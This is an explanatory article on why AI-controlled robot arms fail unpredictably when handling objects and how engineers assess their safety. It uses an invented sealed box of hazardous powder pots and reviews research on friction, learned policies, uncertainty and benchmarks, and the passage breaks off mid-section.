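# Unpredictable behaviour in AI-controlled robots and how to assure their safety

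## What unpredictability means when a robot handles objects

Most industrial robot arms repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance. The arm goes to a fixed point, closes its gripper and goes to another fixed point, which works as long as the parts always lie in the same place. An AI-controlled arm can cope with an object that has shifted, because a learned controller, called a policy, turns camera images and joint positions into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models. Developers take a model pretrained on images and text and train it further to output movements, and operators can then give it instructions in ordinary language. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's most capable model of this kind and lists dexterity, reliability and safety among its improvements.

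This flexibility makes failures harder to predict. An arm running the same policy can place an object correctly dozens of times and then drop it, with no visible change in conditions. If the object is hazardous, someone has to show beforehand that such failures are rare enough or harmless enough to accept, which engineers call assurance.

### An arm in a sealed box

The following example and its numbers are invented. A sealed box with thick windows and filtered air holds a robot arm, two cameras and a tray of metal pots full of hazardous powder. The arm has to pick up a pot, carry it across the box and lower it into a packaging port, an opening in the wall through which the pot leaves in a sealed container. People work on the other side of the windows.

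The arm can drop the pot, spilling powder inside the box that takes a long time to clean up. It can crush the pot, which may also spill powder and can leave the pot too bent to fit the port. The worst failure is a breach of containment, in which the arm or the pot hits a window or damages the port's seal and powder escapes into air that people breathe. Missing the pot when grasping is also a failure, but it hurts nobody and the arm can try again.

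### How a policy learns and runs

Developers usually train such a policy by behavioural cloning. A person steers the arm through the task many times while a computer records, at each moment $t$, the observation $o_t$ (images and joint positions) and the action $a_t$ that the person chose. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the simplest version of the training step as

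$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(o_t,\,a_t)} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

The formula selects the policy that gives the highest probability to what the demonstrators actually did, out of all the policies the network can represent. It has no term for pots or spills. The policy learns what people tended to do when the cameras showed a scene like the current one, and it learns nothing directly about scenes that no demonstrator produced.

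Lazzati and colleagues point out that nearly every large robot policy now predicts several actions at once. The policy receives a camera image and computes a probability distribution over action chunks, which are short sequences of movements. The software draws one chunk from that distribution, and the arm carries out all or part of it without using any new image. Then the cycle repeats. A rollout, or trial, is one complete attempt, from the first image until the pot sits in the port or the time runs out. The layout is the starting arrangement of pots, arm and surroundings.

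Because of the draw, the same image can lead to different movements on different occasions. When Lazzati and colleagues use a simple pass-or-fail score, they count a rollout as a success if it reaches a successful state before the time limit. An arm that scrapes the window and then seats the pot in the port within that limit therefore passes.

### Random, unreliable, opaque, unpredictable

People who call a robot unpredictable may mean any of four things. Randomness is variation in the outcome from identical starting conditions. Unreliability is a low success rate. Opacity means that nobody can trace how the inputs produced the output. Unpredictability is how hard it is to tell, before the rollout begins, how it will go. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) describes predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an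 AI system will do, and applies it to correct outcomes as well as wrong ones. For example, if an arm has always carried pots low over the tray and one day delivers a pot by swinging it past the window, it has surprised its operators without failing.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns the idea into a quantity. Let $x$ be what the forecaster knows before the rollout, $v$ the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $\hat{p}(x)$ a forecast of the probability of success. In simplified notation, unpredictability is

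$$U = \min_{\hat{p}\, \in\, \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p}(x) - v)^2\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of forecasting methods that a budget $b$ of data, time and computing power allows. The squared gap between forecast and result is the Brier score, one of several scoring rules that would work, and a score of zero means perfect forecasts. The definition therefore measures unpredictability relative to the best forecasting method the budget allows. A team with a force sensor and a thousand past rollouts may be able to predict an arm's behaviour when a team with neither cannot.

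An arm that drops every pot is useless but perfectly predictable ($U = 0$), because the forecast "it will drop the pot" is always right. If a gripper instead slips at random in 30% of attempts, whatever the layout, the best possible forecast is always a 0.7 chance of success. The score is then $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, the same figure the paper gives for a biased coin. More computing cannot lower this score, but the team knows the failure rate about as well as anyone could and can work out how many spills to expect in a year.

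A deterministic arm can still leave its team unable to predict when it will fail. Suppose the same starting layout always gives the same result, but the layouts that fail are scattered among those that succeed. The arm might safely handle a pot 31 mm from the edge of the tray, drop it at 32 mm, and handle it safely at 33 mm. $U$ would be zero if the team could use any possible forecasting method, but in practice nobody can find the perfect forecaster, so the team has to guess.

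An average success rate doesn't show how predictable a robot's failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that each score 62.5% on average. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, and a simple curve predicts them. For two others, neither bends nor fog helps much in predicting failures. Opacity is different from unpredictability, because operators may have no idea what happens inside a network and still learn that the arm fumbles any pot near the left wall. Explanations also tend to come after a failure, whereas predictability concerns whether anyone could have foreseen it.

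The definition can hide serious safety failures because it averages over rollouts. An arm that fails at random once in a thousand rollouts scores about 0.001, which is nearly perfect, even if nobody foresees any of its failures and one of them is a breach.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

A forecast can be uncertain because outcomes vary even under a given description of the system (aleatory uncertainty), or because of missing knowledge, which more evidence could reduce (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would say fifty-fifty both times, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

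The words "under a given description" matter because variation that looks like chance may have a cause that nobody has measured. Suppose the arm in the box attempts 100 pots from what the log records as the same layout, and 8 slip out of the gripper (invented figures). If the log records only each pot's position, the slips are aleatory, because they occur at a rate of 8% and there is no way to tell which pots will slip. Now suppose a technician had also recorded whether each pot had a film of powder on its side, and 10 did, including all 8 that slipped. Under that description, the clean pots show no variation, since none of them slipped.

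Some uncertainty remains for the dusty pots, since 2 in 10 still held. The team is now also unsure of their slip rate, because ten pots are very few to estimate it from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same trade-off in general terms. Adding a feature can separate cases that used to overlap, which reduces aleatoric uncertainty, but the model then needs more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty grows.

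Writers disagree about how fundamental the distinction is. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the person who analyses it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, take a more pragmatic view and call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and treats the boundary as the analyst's choice. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts this for many practical sources of uncertainty but sees clear limits to the view in fundamental physics. Those limits hardly matter for a robot handling dusty pots, and the pragmatic reading is more useful to a robot team because it leads them to ask what to measure next.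 It is also a reason not to rely on ready-made labels. Simula's *UncerTax*, a classification of uncertainties in robots that adapt to their circumstances, lists sensor noise as aleatory and machine-learning components as epistemic. That is a reasonable starting list, but a team that can buy a better camera may want to reclassify sensor noise as epistemic.

Mixing the two kinds can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Li and colleagues give the example of a structure whose strength averages 50 units, with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed and independent, the probability that load exceeds strength is 0.0027. This assumes the averages are known exactly. If the average strength were 45, the same formula would give about 0.010, nearly four times as much. An engineer with only a few strength measurements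 could hardly rule out an average of 45, and should report a range of probabilities.

The description may also lack the right variables, which *The frame problem in quantitative practice* calls ontological uncertainty. If a pot has stuck to the tray and nobody considered that it could, neither an error bar on friction nor a slip rate will account for this.

### Treating a fixed model's failures as random

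Safety engineers have their own way of dividing up failures. As Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the older practice, it dealt mainly with random hardware failures, such as a motor that burns out, and with design faults, such as software bugs. A failure from a design fault is systematic: it comes back whenever its triggering condition comes back, and the remedy is to find the fault and remove it. (Some statisticians use "systematic" as another word for epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* advises against that, and the engineers' sense is different anyway.)

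A trained policy doesn't fit neatly into either class. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out the problem for models that stop learning before deployment. Such a model is fixed software that gives the same output for the same input, so its failures are in principle systematic. An image that leads to a bad grasp today will do so again tomorrow. For a policy that draws its action chunks at random, this holds only if the random numbers count as part of the input.

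An engineer can do little with that fact, because nobody can write down which inputs cause failure. There is no complete specification to check against, because the training data serves as the specification. Adelard also describes the output as often "a poorly behaved function of the inputs", so a robot that succeeds at two neighbouring pot positions may still fail at the position between them. Retraining to fix one error also changes the behaviour on every other input. Adelard concludes that it is more practical to treat the failures as stochastic and give them a rate.

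It is worth being clear about where the randomness in that rate comes from. Write $F$ for the set of starting conditions on which the policy fails, and $D$ for the mix of conditions that it meets in use. The failure rate is

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}(x \in F)$$

The policy determines $F$, and all the randomness comes from $D$. In an invented example, the arm in the box fails on every pot within 5 cm of the left wall and on no others. If the people who load the tray put 2% of pots there, the failure rate is 2%. If a new technician puts 10% of pots there, the failure rate rises to 10%, even though the policy hasn't changed.

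A rate measured in testing is therefore reliable only if future inputs come from the same mix as the test inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin, whose bias can be learned from repeated tosses unless somebody may swap the coin between them. For this reason, Adelard asks for analysis to show that test data match the inputs the system receives in operation. Splitting one data set into training and test parts, as is common, cannot show this because both parts share the same gaps.

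The usual arithmetic also assumes that rollouts are independent, which is easier to overlook. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events that seem separate dependent. Suppose the team thinks the arm's failure rate is either 1% or 5%, with even odds (again invented), which averages 3%. If it treated 100 rollouts as independent draws at 3%, it would put the chance of a clean run at about 5%. The correct figure is about 19%, because a clean run is much more likely at a true rate of 1% than at 3%. And if the true rate is 5%, every arm with a copy of that policy has the same problem at once. Adelard makes a similar point about fleets, where spreading a task over many identical AI systems may achieve little if one fault makes them all fail.

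Treating failures as random has another drawback. Many standard techniques for random failures trace a system's failure back to the failure of a component, and Adelard holds that nobody can do this for current AI models. The team therefore learns little beyond the failure rate. The rate is still useful if it is always reported with its conditions, for example 2% with these pots, this tray and this way of loading it.

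### Why handling objects is hard to foresee

Handling objects adds problems that software for sorting X-ray images doesn't have, and the most obvious comes from contact. While the arm moves through free air, a one-millimetre error in the command produces an error of roughly one millimetre in the arm's position. Once the fingers touch a pot, the same error can determine whether the pot settles into the grip or tips over. Friction prevents slipping only up to a limit, so the pot may hold in one attempt and slip in another, even if no camera could tell their starting conditions apart.

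A robot's errors also change the images it acts on next, whereas software that misreads one X-ray doesn't change the next one. If an arm nudges a pot, its next image may be unlike anything in the demonstrations, and its next action is then likely to be worse. Roboticists call this compounding error. Action chunks also delay the arm's response to new images. Suppose an arm performs 20 actions a second and finishes a chunk of 20 before using a new image. It then moves for a full second based on an old image, and by the end of that second a sliding pot may have left the tray.

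A missed grasp wastes a few seconds, but a breach of containment cannot be undone, and no team can repeat the experiment until it has seen enough breaches to estimate their rate. Two policies can both succeed in 98% of rollouts even though one fails only by missing its grasp and the other occasionally hits the window. Adelard expects the justification for using such a system to rest mostly on the whole installation and its ability to tolerate or catch the AI component's failures, and less on confidence in the component itself. Engineers set out that kind of justification in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. For the sealed box, the safety case would have to connect the trials, the limits on the arm's movement and the strength of the windows to a claim about drops, crushed pots and breaches.

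## Variation from contact, objects and hardware

A robot's results would vary even if no AI controlled it. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) reports a small example from a two-armed robot. The researchers got exactly the same actions when they recomputed the policy's saved actions on a computer. But when they replayed the same opening movements on the real robot and then let the policy take over, the arm didn't reliably head in the same direction. Presumably the robot or the scene had changed just enough to alter what the policy did next.

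### Friction, contact and the object

A gripper holds a pot by friction. In the simplest model, Coulomb's law, two surfaces resist sliding up to a force of $\mu N$, where $N$ is the force pressing them together and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. Two fingers can therefore lift a pot of weight $W$ only if

$$2\mu N \ge W$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pot in the sealed box weighs 5 newtons and each finger presses with 10 newtons. The grip holds if $\mu$ is at least 0.25. If $\mu$ is 0.28 for clean metal and 0.23 for metal with a film of powder, the same command will lift a clean pot but drop one coated in powder. Squeezing with 15 newtons would hold both, but would also be more likely to crush a pot.

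Coulomb's law treats the friction coefficient $\mu$ as a single number for each pair of materials. Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016), in *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, dragged a steel block over four flat surfaces and found that $\mu$ varied on all of them. Its standard deviation from spot to spot ranged from 0.016 on Delrin, a hard plastic, to 0.064 on rubbery polyurethane. On polyurethane, friction was about one and a half times as strong in some directions as in others, and it rose sharply with speed. Rubbing also polished the surfaces, and after 100 passes the coefficient had fallen by about 22% on Delrin but only 2% on polyurethane.

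The exact point of contact matters as well. *IPC-GraspSim* (2021) shows a gripper attempting the same grasp on the corner of a cube twice. The grasp fails when the gripper is slightly too far from the cube and succeeds when it is slightly closer. Soft finger pads and soft objects add to the problem because they change shape under pressure, which affects where and how firmly they touch.

Weight and shape have less obvious effects. Two pots of powder can look identical to a camera but tip differently if the powder in one has settled to the side. Stüber, Zito and Stolkin (2019), in *Let's Push Things Forward*, point out that nobody usually knows how an object's weight is spread over the surface beneath it, so nobody can predict exactly how friction will turn it when it is pushed. To study this, Bauza, Alet and colleagues, in *omnipush dataset*, built 250 objects with different shapes and mass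 distributions and recorded 250 pushes of each.

### Sensors, calibration and wear

A robot misjudges where things are even before its fingers touch anything. *Optimization Model for Planning Precision Grasps with Multi-Fingered Hands* (2019) lists the errors in one laboratory setup. The camera-to-robot alignment was off by about 3 mm, the hand mounting by about 1° and the finger joints by about 2°. Signals between the programs were also about 0.1 seconds out of sync. The researchers attribute one failed grasp to the fingers making contact at different times.

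Arms also differ in repeatability, which is how precisely they return to a commanded position. The ISO 9283 standard defines it as the average distance from the mean position plus three standard deviations of that distance. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) reports 2.63 mm for its arm, compared with about 0.1 mm for collaborative arms with high-ratio gears. An error of 2.63 mm could be enough to stop a pot from entering a tight port.

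These errors can grow with use. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the same command can produce a different interaction as finger pads wear, a camera mount shifts or motors warm up. But drift isn't always fast. In *MIDAS Hand* (2026), a robot hand made 5,143 grasps in two hours with no obvious rise in fingertip position error. That is good evidence about the motors over that period, but it doesn't show how the hand will grip after six months.

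The right remedy depends on the cause of the failure. *Physical AI* recommends repair and recalibration for a loose camera mount, and more demonstrations or a revised policy when the robot sees a new cap shape correctly but still fails on it. Retraining the policy to cope with a loose mount hides the fault, and the mount may move again.

### Pushing the same block thousands of times

The most detailed measurements of contact variation come from physics experiments at MIT in which a robot, with no AI policy, pushed a block across a table. Yu and colleagues fixed a steel rod to an industrial arm that could position it to within 0.1 mm. A force sensor measured the push, and a motion-capture system tracked the block to within 0.5 mm. The block was a steel square, 90 mm on each side, weighing 837 grams.

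The arm pushed the block 15 cm in a straight line at 20 mm per second, always starting halfway between the middle of one side and its corner. It did this 2,000 times on each of four surfaces. The final positions had a standard deviation of 3.4 mm on Delrin, 5.5 mm on ABS (another hard plastic), 8.1 mm on plywood and 11.7 mm on polyurethane. On ABS, the final positions also formed at least three clusters, so an average and a standard deviation describe them poorly.

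Repeating one push 2,000 times cannot show whether other pushes vary as much, so *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (Bauza and Rodriguez, 2017) used the same apparatus to repeat each of more than 300 different pushes 100 times. The pushes were 1 cm long and covered 11 contact points along one side of the block and angles from −1.5 to +1.5 radians in steps of 0.1.

The spread was typically between 10% and 40% of the expected movement, and it varied by up to a factor of ten between pushes. Some pushes brought the block to nearly the same place every time, others scattered it, and a few produced results that clustered around more than one outcome. Mostly the same pushes scattered the block regardless of the surface. Because the tracking system was very precise, Bauza and Rodriguez attribute most of the spread to the pushing itself rather than to measurement error.

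They then compared two statistical models of the block's motion, one assuming equal noise for every push and one letting the noise depend on the push. Both predicted the average movement about equally well, but the second described the range of outcomes clearly better. A single figure for "the noise of the robot" would therefore be misleading. A planner with data on how much the outcome of each push varies could avoid the least predictable pushes.

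### How much of the noise was structure

Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, re-examined the runs of 2,000 pushes to find out why the outcomes of identical pushes formed clusters. They traced much of the clustering to how the arm reset the experiment. After each push, the arm dropped the rod into a ring on top of the block and dragged the block back towards the middle. The block returned to roughly the same place but often faced a different way, so the next push, though identical relative to the block, ran in a different direction across the surface.

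The starting angle would make no difference if friction were equal in all directions. When Ma and Rodriguez redrew the paths relative to the table, paths that started at different angles bent in different directions and seldom crossed. The cycle of pushing and dragging also favoured certain starting angles, so the results formed clusters. On ABS, for example, the block kept returning to one starting direction for about 150 pushes, then moved to another and stayed there. A simulation with direction-dependent friction on plywood reproduced the effect, and the block settled into a preferred direction within 50 cycles wherever it began.

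To see how much this explained, they fitted a curve that predicts the result from the starting angle. If $\sigma$ is the original standard deviation and $e$ is the typical error left after using the curve, the share of the variance explained is

$$1 - \frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The shares below follow from the values of $\sigma$ and $e$ that Ma and Rodriguez report. The main direction is the one in which the block travelled furthest.

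| Surface | Original spread, main direction | Spread left | Explained, main direction | Explained, other direction | Explained, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyurethane | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Plywood | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm | 84% | 90% | 81% |
| ABS | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm | 63% | 4% | 13% |
| Delrin | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm | 75% | 30% | 0% |

On polyurethane, the surface that looked most random, almost all the variation came from an angle that the earlier analysis had ignored. The curve explained much less of the variation on the two hard plastics. Ma and Rodriguez think wear is the likely reason, because the block kept sliding over the same patch and the friction there changed during the run. Their analysis covers only the long runs, so it doesn't explain the spread in the grid of 300 pushes. The percentages are also for a steel block on a flat sheet and wouldn't apply to a gripper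 lifting a pot.

The method does carry over, because it involves recording one more variable and checking whether the noise shrinks, as with the film of powder on the pots. Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*, applied a similar method to the arm itself. They sent an industrial arm back to the same joint positions for about 14 hours and saw its tip drift slowly with the room's temperature. In a separate test over 4,571 poses, a model of the arm's geometry alone predicted the tip's position with a mean error of 102 micrometres. Adding bending, heat expansion and gear errors to the model cut the mean error to 27 micrometres without any change to the hardware.

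Engineers can also remove such variation mechanically, without better sensing. In *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping*, Zhou, Bagnell and Mason (2017) describe earlier work in which engineers used pushing to funnel an object into a known position, and built a flexible wrist device that helps a peg slide into a hole despite small errors. They also warn that controlling a robot's surroundings carefully is expensive and inflexible. In the sealed box, where the task hardly changes, tapered sockets that centre each pot in the tray would probably be worth the money.

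### Replaying one recorded movement

A team can find out how much variation comes from the hardware and the contact by running the robot without its policy. Hugging Face's *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots*, a tutorial for low-cost arms, describes a function that replays a recorded movement and recommends it for testing repeatability.

In the sealed box, a technician could steer the arm through one successful placement, using a pot of harmless powder, while the software stores every command. The arm then repeats the stored commands 50 times without using its cameras, with the pot starting in the same socket each time. A separate measuring camera records each final position. Suppose the port tolerates an error of 2 mm to either side (all these numbers are invented). If the final positions have a standard deviation of 0.4 mm, contact and hardware can hardly explain frequent misses on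 this movement. If it is 1.5 mm and the errors follow a normal curve, about 18% of placements will miss with no AI involved. The team should plot the positions before relying on that calculation, since the pushing results often didn't follow a normal curve.

Replaying the same motor commands works much better on some real tasks than on others. In *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026) put objects back where they had been in a successful demonstration and replayed the motor commands 20 times per task. The replay always flipped a prop fried egg, but it succeeded only 50% of the time at wiping a plate, 46% at cutting celery and 40% at peeling a cucumber. The celery and cucumbers were new each time, so differences between vegetables account for an unknown part of the cutting and peeling failures.

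Even in a simulator, replaying the same actions doesn't always produce the same result. *DexArena* (2026) restored the recorded starting state of 4,112 simulated demonstrations and replayed the actions, and 78% succeeded. The success rate was 98% for opening and closing things but 65% for insertion and assembly. Long or repeated contact seems to magnify differences too small to notice, which is a reason to expect trouble at the packaging port.

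The robot cannot correct its movements during a replay, so the test may overstate how often a policy would fail. One of the policies that Zheng and colleagues trained succeeded in 75% of peeling attempts and 100% of wiping attempts, well above the replay's results, although the rules for placing objects differed. The test can also understate the problem because it repeats a single movement, whereas a policy might choose a different grasp each time, and some grasps may scatter the pot far more than the recorded one. It also misses camera errors, because the stored commands don't depend on camera input. The measured spread includes any error in putting the pot back, so the team should measure the pot's starting position before every replay.

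### Worn props and reset errors in ArmnetBench

*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) reports these problems in an ordinary evaluation of seven AI policies on 12 tasks with inexpensive robot arms. It scored 2,518 rollouts, after discarding two because an operator had reset the scene incorrectly. Some objects wore down during the tests, including a carton of eye drops and the velcro in the cable tasks, which may have made the tasks harder or easier over time. The front camera on one robot was misaligned and the wrist camera on another was slightly blurred for every policy except one, which could have given that policy an advantage unrelated to its training.

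The most serious omission may be that operators varied the objects' starting positions but didn't record them. Nobody can now check whether failures cluster in one part of the workspace, and a check of that kind let Ma and Rodriguez explain much of the pushing data. The researchers deserve credit for listing these faults, since many evaluations probably have similar ones and don't mention them.

Measured success can depend heavily on who resets the scene. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports success going from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same objects, task and model. Some testers found object positions where the policy did well and kept using them. The team got steadier results by overlaying a reference photograph on the live camera image and asking testers to move the objects until the two matched.

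Overall scores can be quite stable under a standard test procedure. In *RoboDojo* (2026), three policies each went through three rounds of 18 real-world tasks, and the standard deviation of a policy's overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. Several individual tasks varied more, especially those with a lot of contact or many stages. The overall figure is reassuring for a buyer comparing general-purpose robots, but it may understate the variation for an arm that does only one contact-heavy task, such as lowering pots into a port.

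## Variation from the learned controller

Even a perfectly repeatable arm would give varying results if its policy varied. Part of that variation comes from training, which makes two models differ, although each stays the same from one rollout to the next. The rest arises again in every rollout, or several times within one. Because of the variation from training, a thousand test rollouts of one model reveal very little about a second model trained on the same data.

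### Demonstrations, seeds and checkpoints

Models differ in the demonstrations they learn from. If skilled demonstrators never let a pot drift off course, no recording shows how to bring it back. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple remedy. While the demonstrator controls the robot, software adds small random disturbances to the movement but records the action that the demonstrator commanded. The recordings then include corrections. Zhang and colleagues advise disturbing only some of the demonstrations, since disturbed ones drift away from the normal path. The amount of noise also needs care. When Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues tried the method on simulated furniture assembly in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), some settings raised the success rate and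 others lowered it.

Demonstrators' habits also end up in the training data. Lazzati and colleagues describe people who, when opening a drawer, pause for several steps at the handle, perhaps to check their grip. The images hardly change during the pause, so a policy that uses only the latest image cannot tell how long the arm has waited. Suppose every demonstrator waits for nine steps and moves on the tenth. The policy then learns to move with 10% probability at each new image. It moves at once in 10% of rollouts and is still waiting after 30 steps in about 4%. This variation comes entirely from the policy's lack of memory, since the demonstrators all waited for the same number of steps.

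The training seed, which sets the network's random initial values among other things, also varies between models. Lazzati and colleagues trained several policies on the same demonstrations from different initial values and combined their outputs. On the simulated Transport task, success rose from 12.6% for a single chunked policy to 41.5% for the combination. Combining the policies helped because they did not all make the same mistakes.

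Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and each checkpoint is in effect a different model. They usually choose one by its validation loss, which measures how badly the policy predicts the actions in demonstrations kept out of training, but a policy with a lower loss can perform worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) trained a policy on a deliberately hard control problem, and its rollouts got worse during training while its validation loss fell. When Zeng and colleagues had real robot arms tip a single pill out of a bottle, the latest checkpoint had a success rate up to 40% lower than an earlier one.

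In simulation, Zeng and colleagues tested the five checkpoints with the lowest validation loss and reported the best result. This probably overstates performance slightly, because the best of five results is partly due to luck. On the real robots, they avoided this bias by choosing a checkpoint from a few preliminary rollouts and then running 20 separate trials on it. A team with the sealed box should do the same, and should treat the result as applying only to that checkpoint.

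### Random draws and rounding

Many policies generate actions by diffusion. The software fills an action chunk with random numbers, and the network, guided by the camera images, removes the noise in several passes until a usable movement remains. Zeng and colleagues used ten passes. In the common version, the starting numbers are the only random element. Each chunk gets new ones, so they vary both between and within rollouts. A 20-second rollout with one chunk per second uses 20 sets of starting numbers.

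The draws matter more at some moments than at others. Lazzati and colleagues saw little sign of their policies choosing between clearly different movements, but Zeng and colleagues did see switching. One simulated robot ran out of time while alternating between pushing a T-shaped block to the right and going round to push it upwards. Another approached a light switch, suddenly turned towards a knob and collided with it. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to short memory. Several continuations fit the last two images, and the policy may produce a different one each time it computes a chunk.

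The team with the sealed box can check this without moving the arm. It can save the images from just before a grasp, have the controller draw 100 action chunks from them, and plot the movements. If all 100 end within a millimetre of each other, the draws contribute little variation at that point. If half go to the left of the pot and half to the right, rollouts will differ even when the images are identical.

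Removing the randomness doesn't always improve performance. A chunked policy predicts each action several times, from successively newer images, so the software can either average these predictions or pick one at random. On a difficult simulated task called Tool Hang, Lazzati and colleagues measured a success rate of 42.2% with averaging and 71.8% with random picking.

Computers add a smaller variation through rounding. They store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order on another chip, with another software version or on another run. Rounding can therefore vary within a rollout, between rollouts and when the computer is replaced.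 It doesn't always vary, and when researchers recomputed the actions of the two-armed robot in the previous section, they got exactly the same results. Rounding differences are usually tiny compared with the scatter from contact, and they matter only if something magnifies them.

### Delays, jitter and dropped frames

The delay between seeing and acting varies within a rollout, because a busy computer takes longer to compute some chunks than others. If an arm moved at 200 mm per second, for example, it would travel 10 mm during a 50-millisecond delay. Lazzati and colleagues found that a real robot still moves slightly when it receives no commands, so stopping the arm while the computer works doesn't fully solve the problem. They instead computed each action while the arm was finishing the previous one, which added a delay of one step, or about 67 milliseconds at 15 actions per second. Zeng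 and colleagues blended the end of each chunk into the action 180 milliseconds into the next chunk. They chose the 180 milliseconds by trial and error, so a team that changes its computer would probably have to tune it again.

Irregularly timed images cause a different problem for policies with memory. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, trained policies on images exactly 0.1 seconds apart and then changed the timing. They halved the rate to five images a second, added jitter by drawing each interval at random from 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, or simulated dropped frames with intervals of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. In one simulated task, a brief cue appeared and the robot had to go through a passage six to nine seconds later. The table gives the average success rates of diffusion policies over three training seeds.

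| Memory | 10 images a second | 5 images a second | Jitter | Dropped frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recurrent memory | 92.0% | 4.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| The same, with the interval as an extra input | 90.0% | 5.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Memory that evolves with measured time | 97.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| The same, with the interval fixed at 0.1 seconds | 97.3% | 0.7% | 32.7% | 0.7% |

The standard memory advances one step per image, so at half the image rate it takes twice as long to reach the same state. Jitter probably did less damage than dropped frames because it increased the average interval to only 0.125 seconds, rather than 0.18. Supplying the interval as an extra input hardly helped, presumably because the interval never changed in training, so the network could not learn how to use it.

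The design by Liang and colleagues builds elapsed time into the update rule. If $h$ is the memory, $\hat{h}$ the value it is moving towards, $\Delta$ the measured interval and $\tau$ a time constant that the network predicts, then

$$h_{\text{new}} = e^{-\Delta/\tau}\,h_{\text{old}} + (1 - e^{-\Delta/\tau})\,\hat{h}$$

With $\hat{h}$ and $\tau$ held fixed, two updates of 0.1 seconds have the same effect as one of 0.2 seconds. Even with this rule, success fell from 88% to 66% when frames dropped out in a task that required holding a button down for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds.

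Liang and colleagues chose these tasks because they depend on timing or memory, so ordinary picking and placing would probably be affected less. But a job in the sealed box could include such a step, for example holding a pot still for three seconds while the port's seal closes. A camera that drops frames when the computer is busy could cause a failure there that never appeared in testing.

### How small errors grow

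Any of these differences can start small and grow. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the arm's position after $t$ steps and the position a demonstrator would have reached. A simple model of compounding error is

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d$$

Here $d$ is the new error that the policy makes at each step, and $a$ is the factor by which the existing error shrinks or grows. If the error starts at zero, then after $n$ steps it is $d\,(a^n - 1)/(a - 1)$, or $nd$ when $a = 1$. For a hypothetical error of $d = 0.1$ mm per step and a task of 100 steps, the final error is about 2 mm for $a = 0.95$, 10 mm for $a = 1$ and 261 mm for $a = 1.05$, though a real arm would hit something before its error grew to 261 mm.

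Better training that halves $d$ would still leave an error of about 130 mm in the last case, whereas reducing $a$ from 1.05 to 1 with $d$ unchanged would cut the error to 10 mm. The factor $a$ also multiplies a single disturbance at each step. A difference of 0.01 mm at the start grows to 1.3 mm over 100 steps at $a = 1.05$ and almost disappears at $a = 0.95$. Rounding alone is therefore unlikely to matter unless it changes which movement the policy produces or whether a finger touches a pot.

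The factor $a$ depends partly on the physics. A tapered socket guides a pot back to the centre, which makes $a$ less than 1, while a pot that starts to turn under an off-centre push may keep turning. The value of $a$ also depends on how the policy responds to a displaced pot, and the demonstrations may contain no images of one.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

A system is stable, in the strong sense used here, if the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that imitation can be unsafe even in such a system, and even when the demonstrator's policy is simple.

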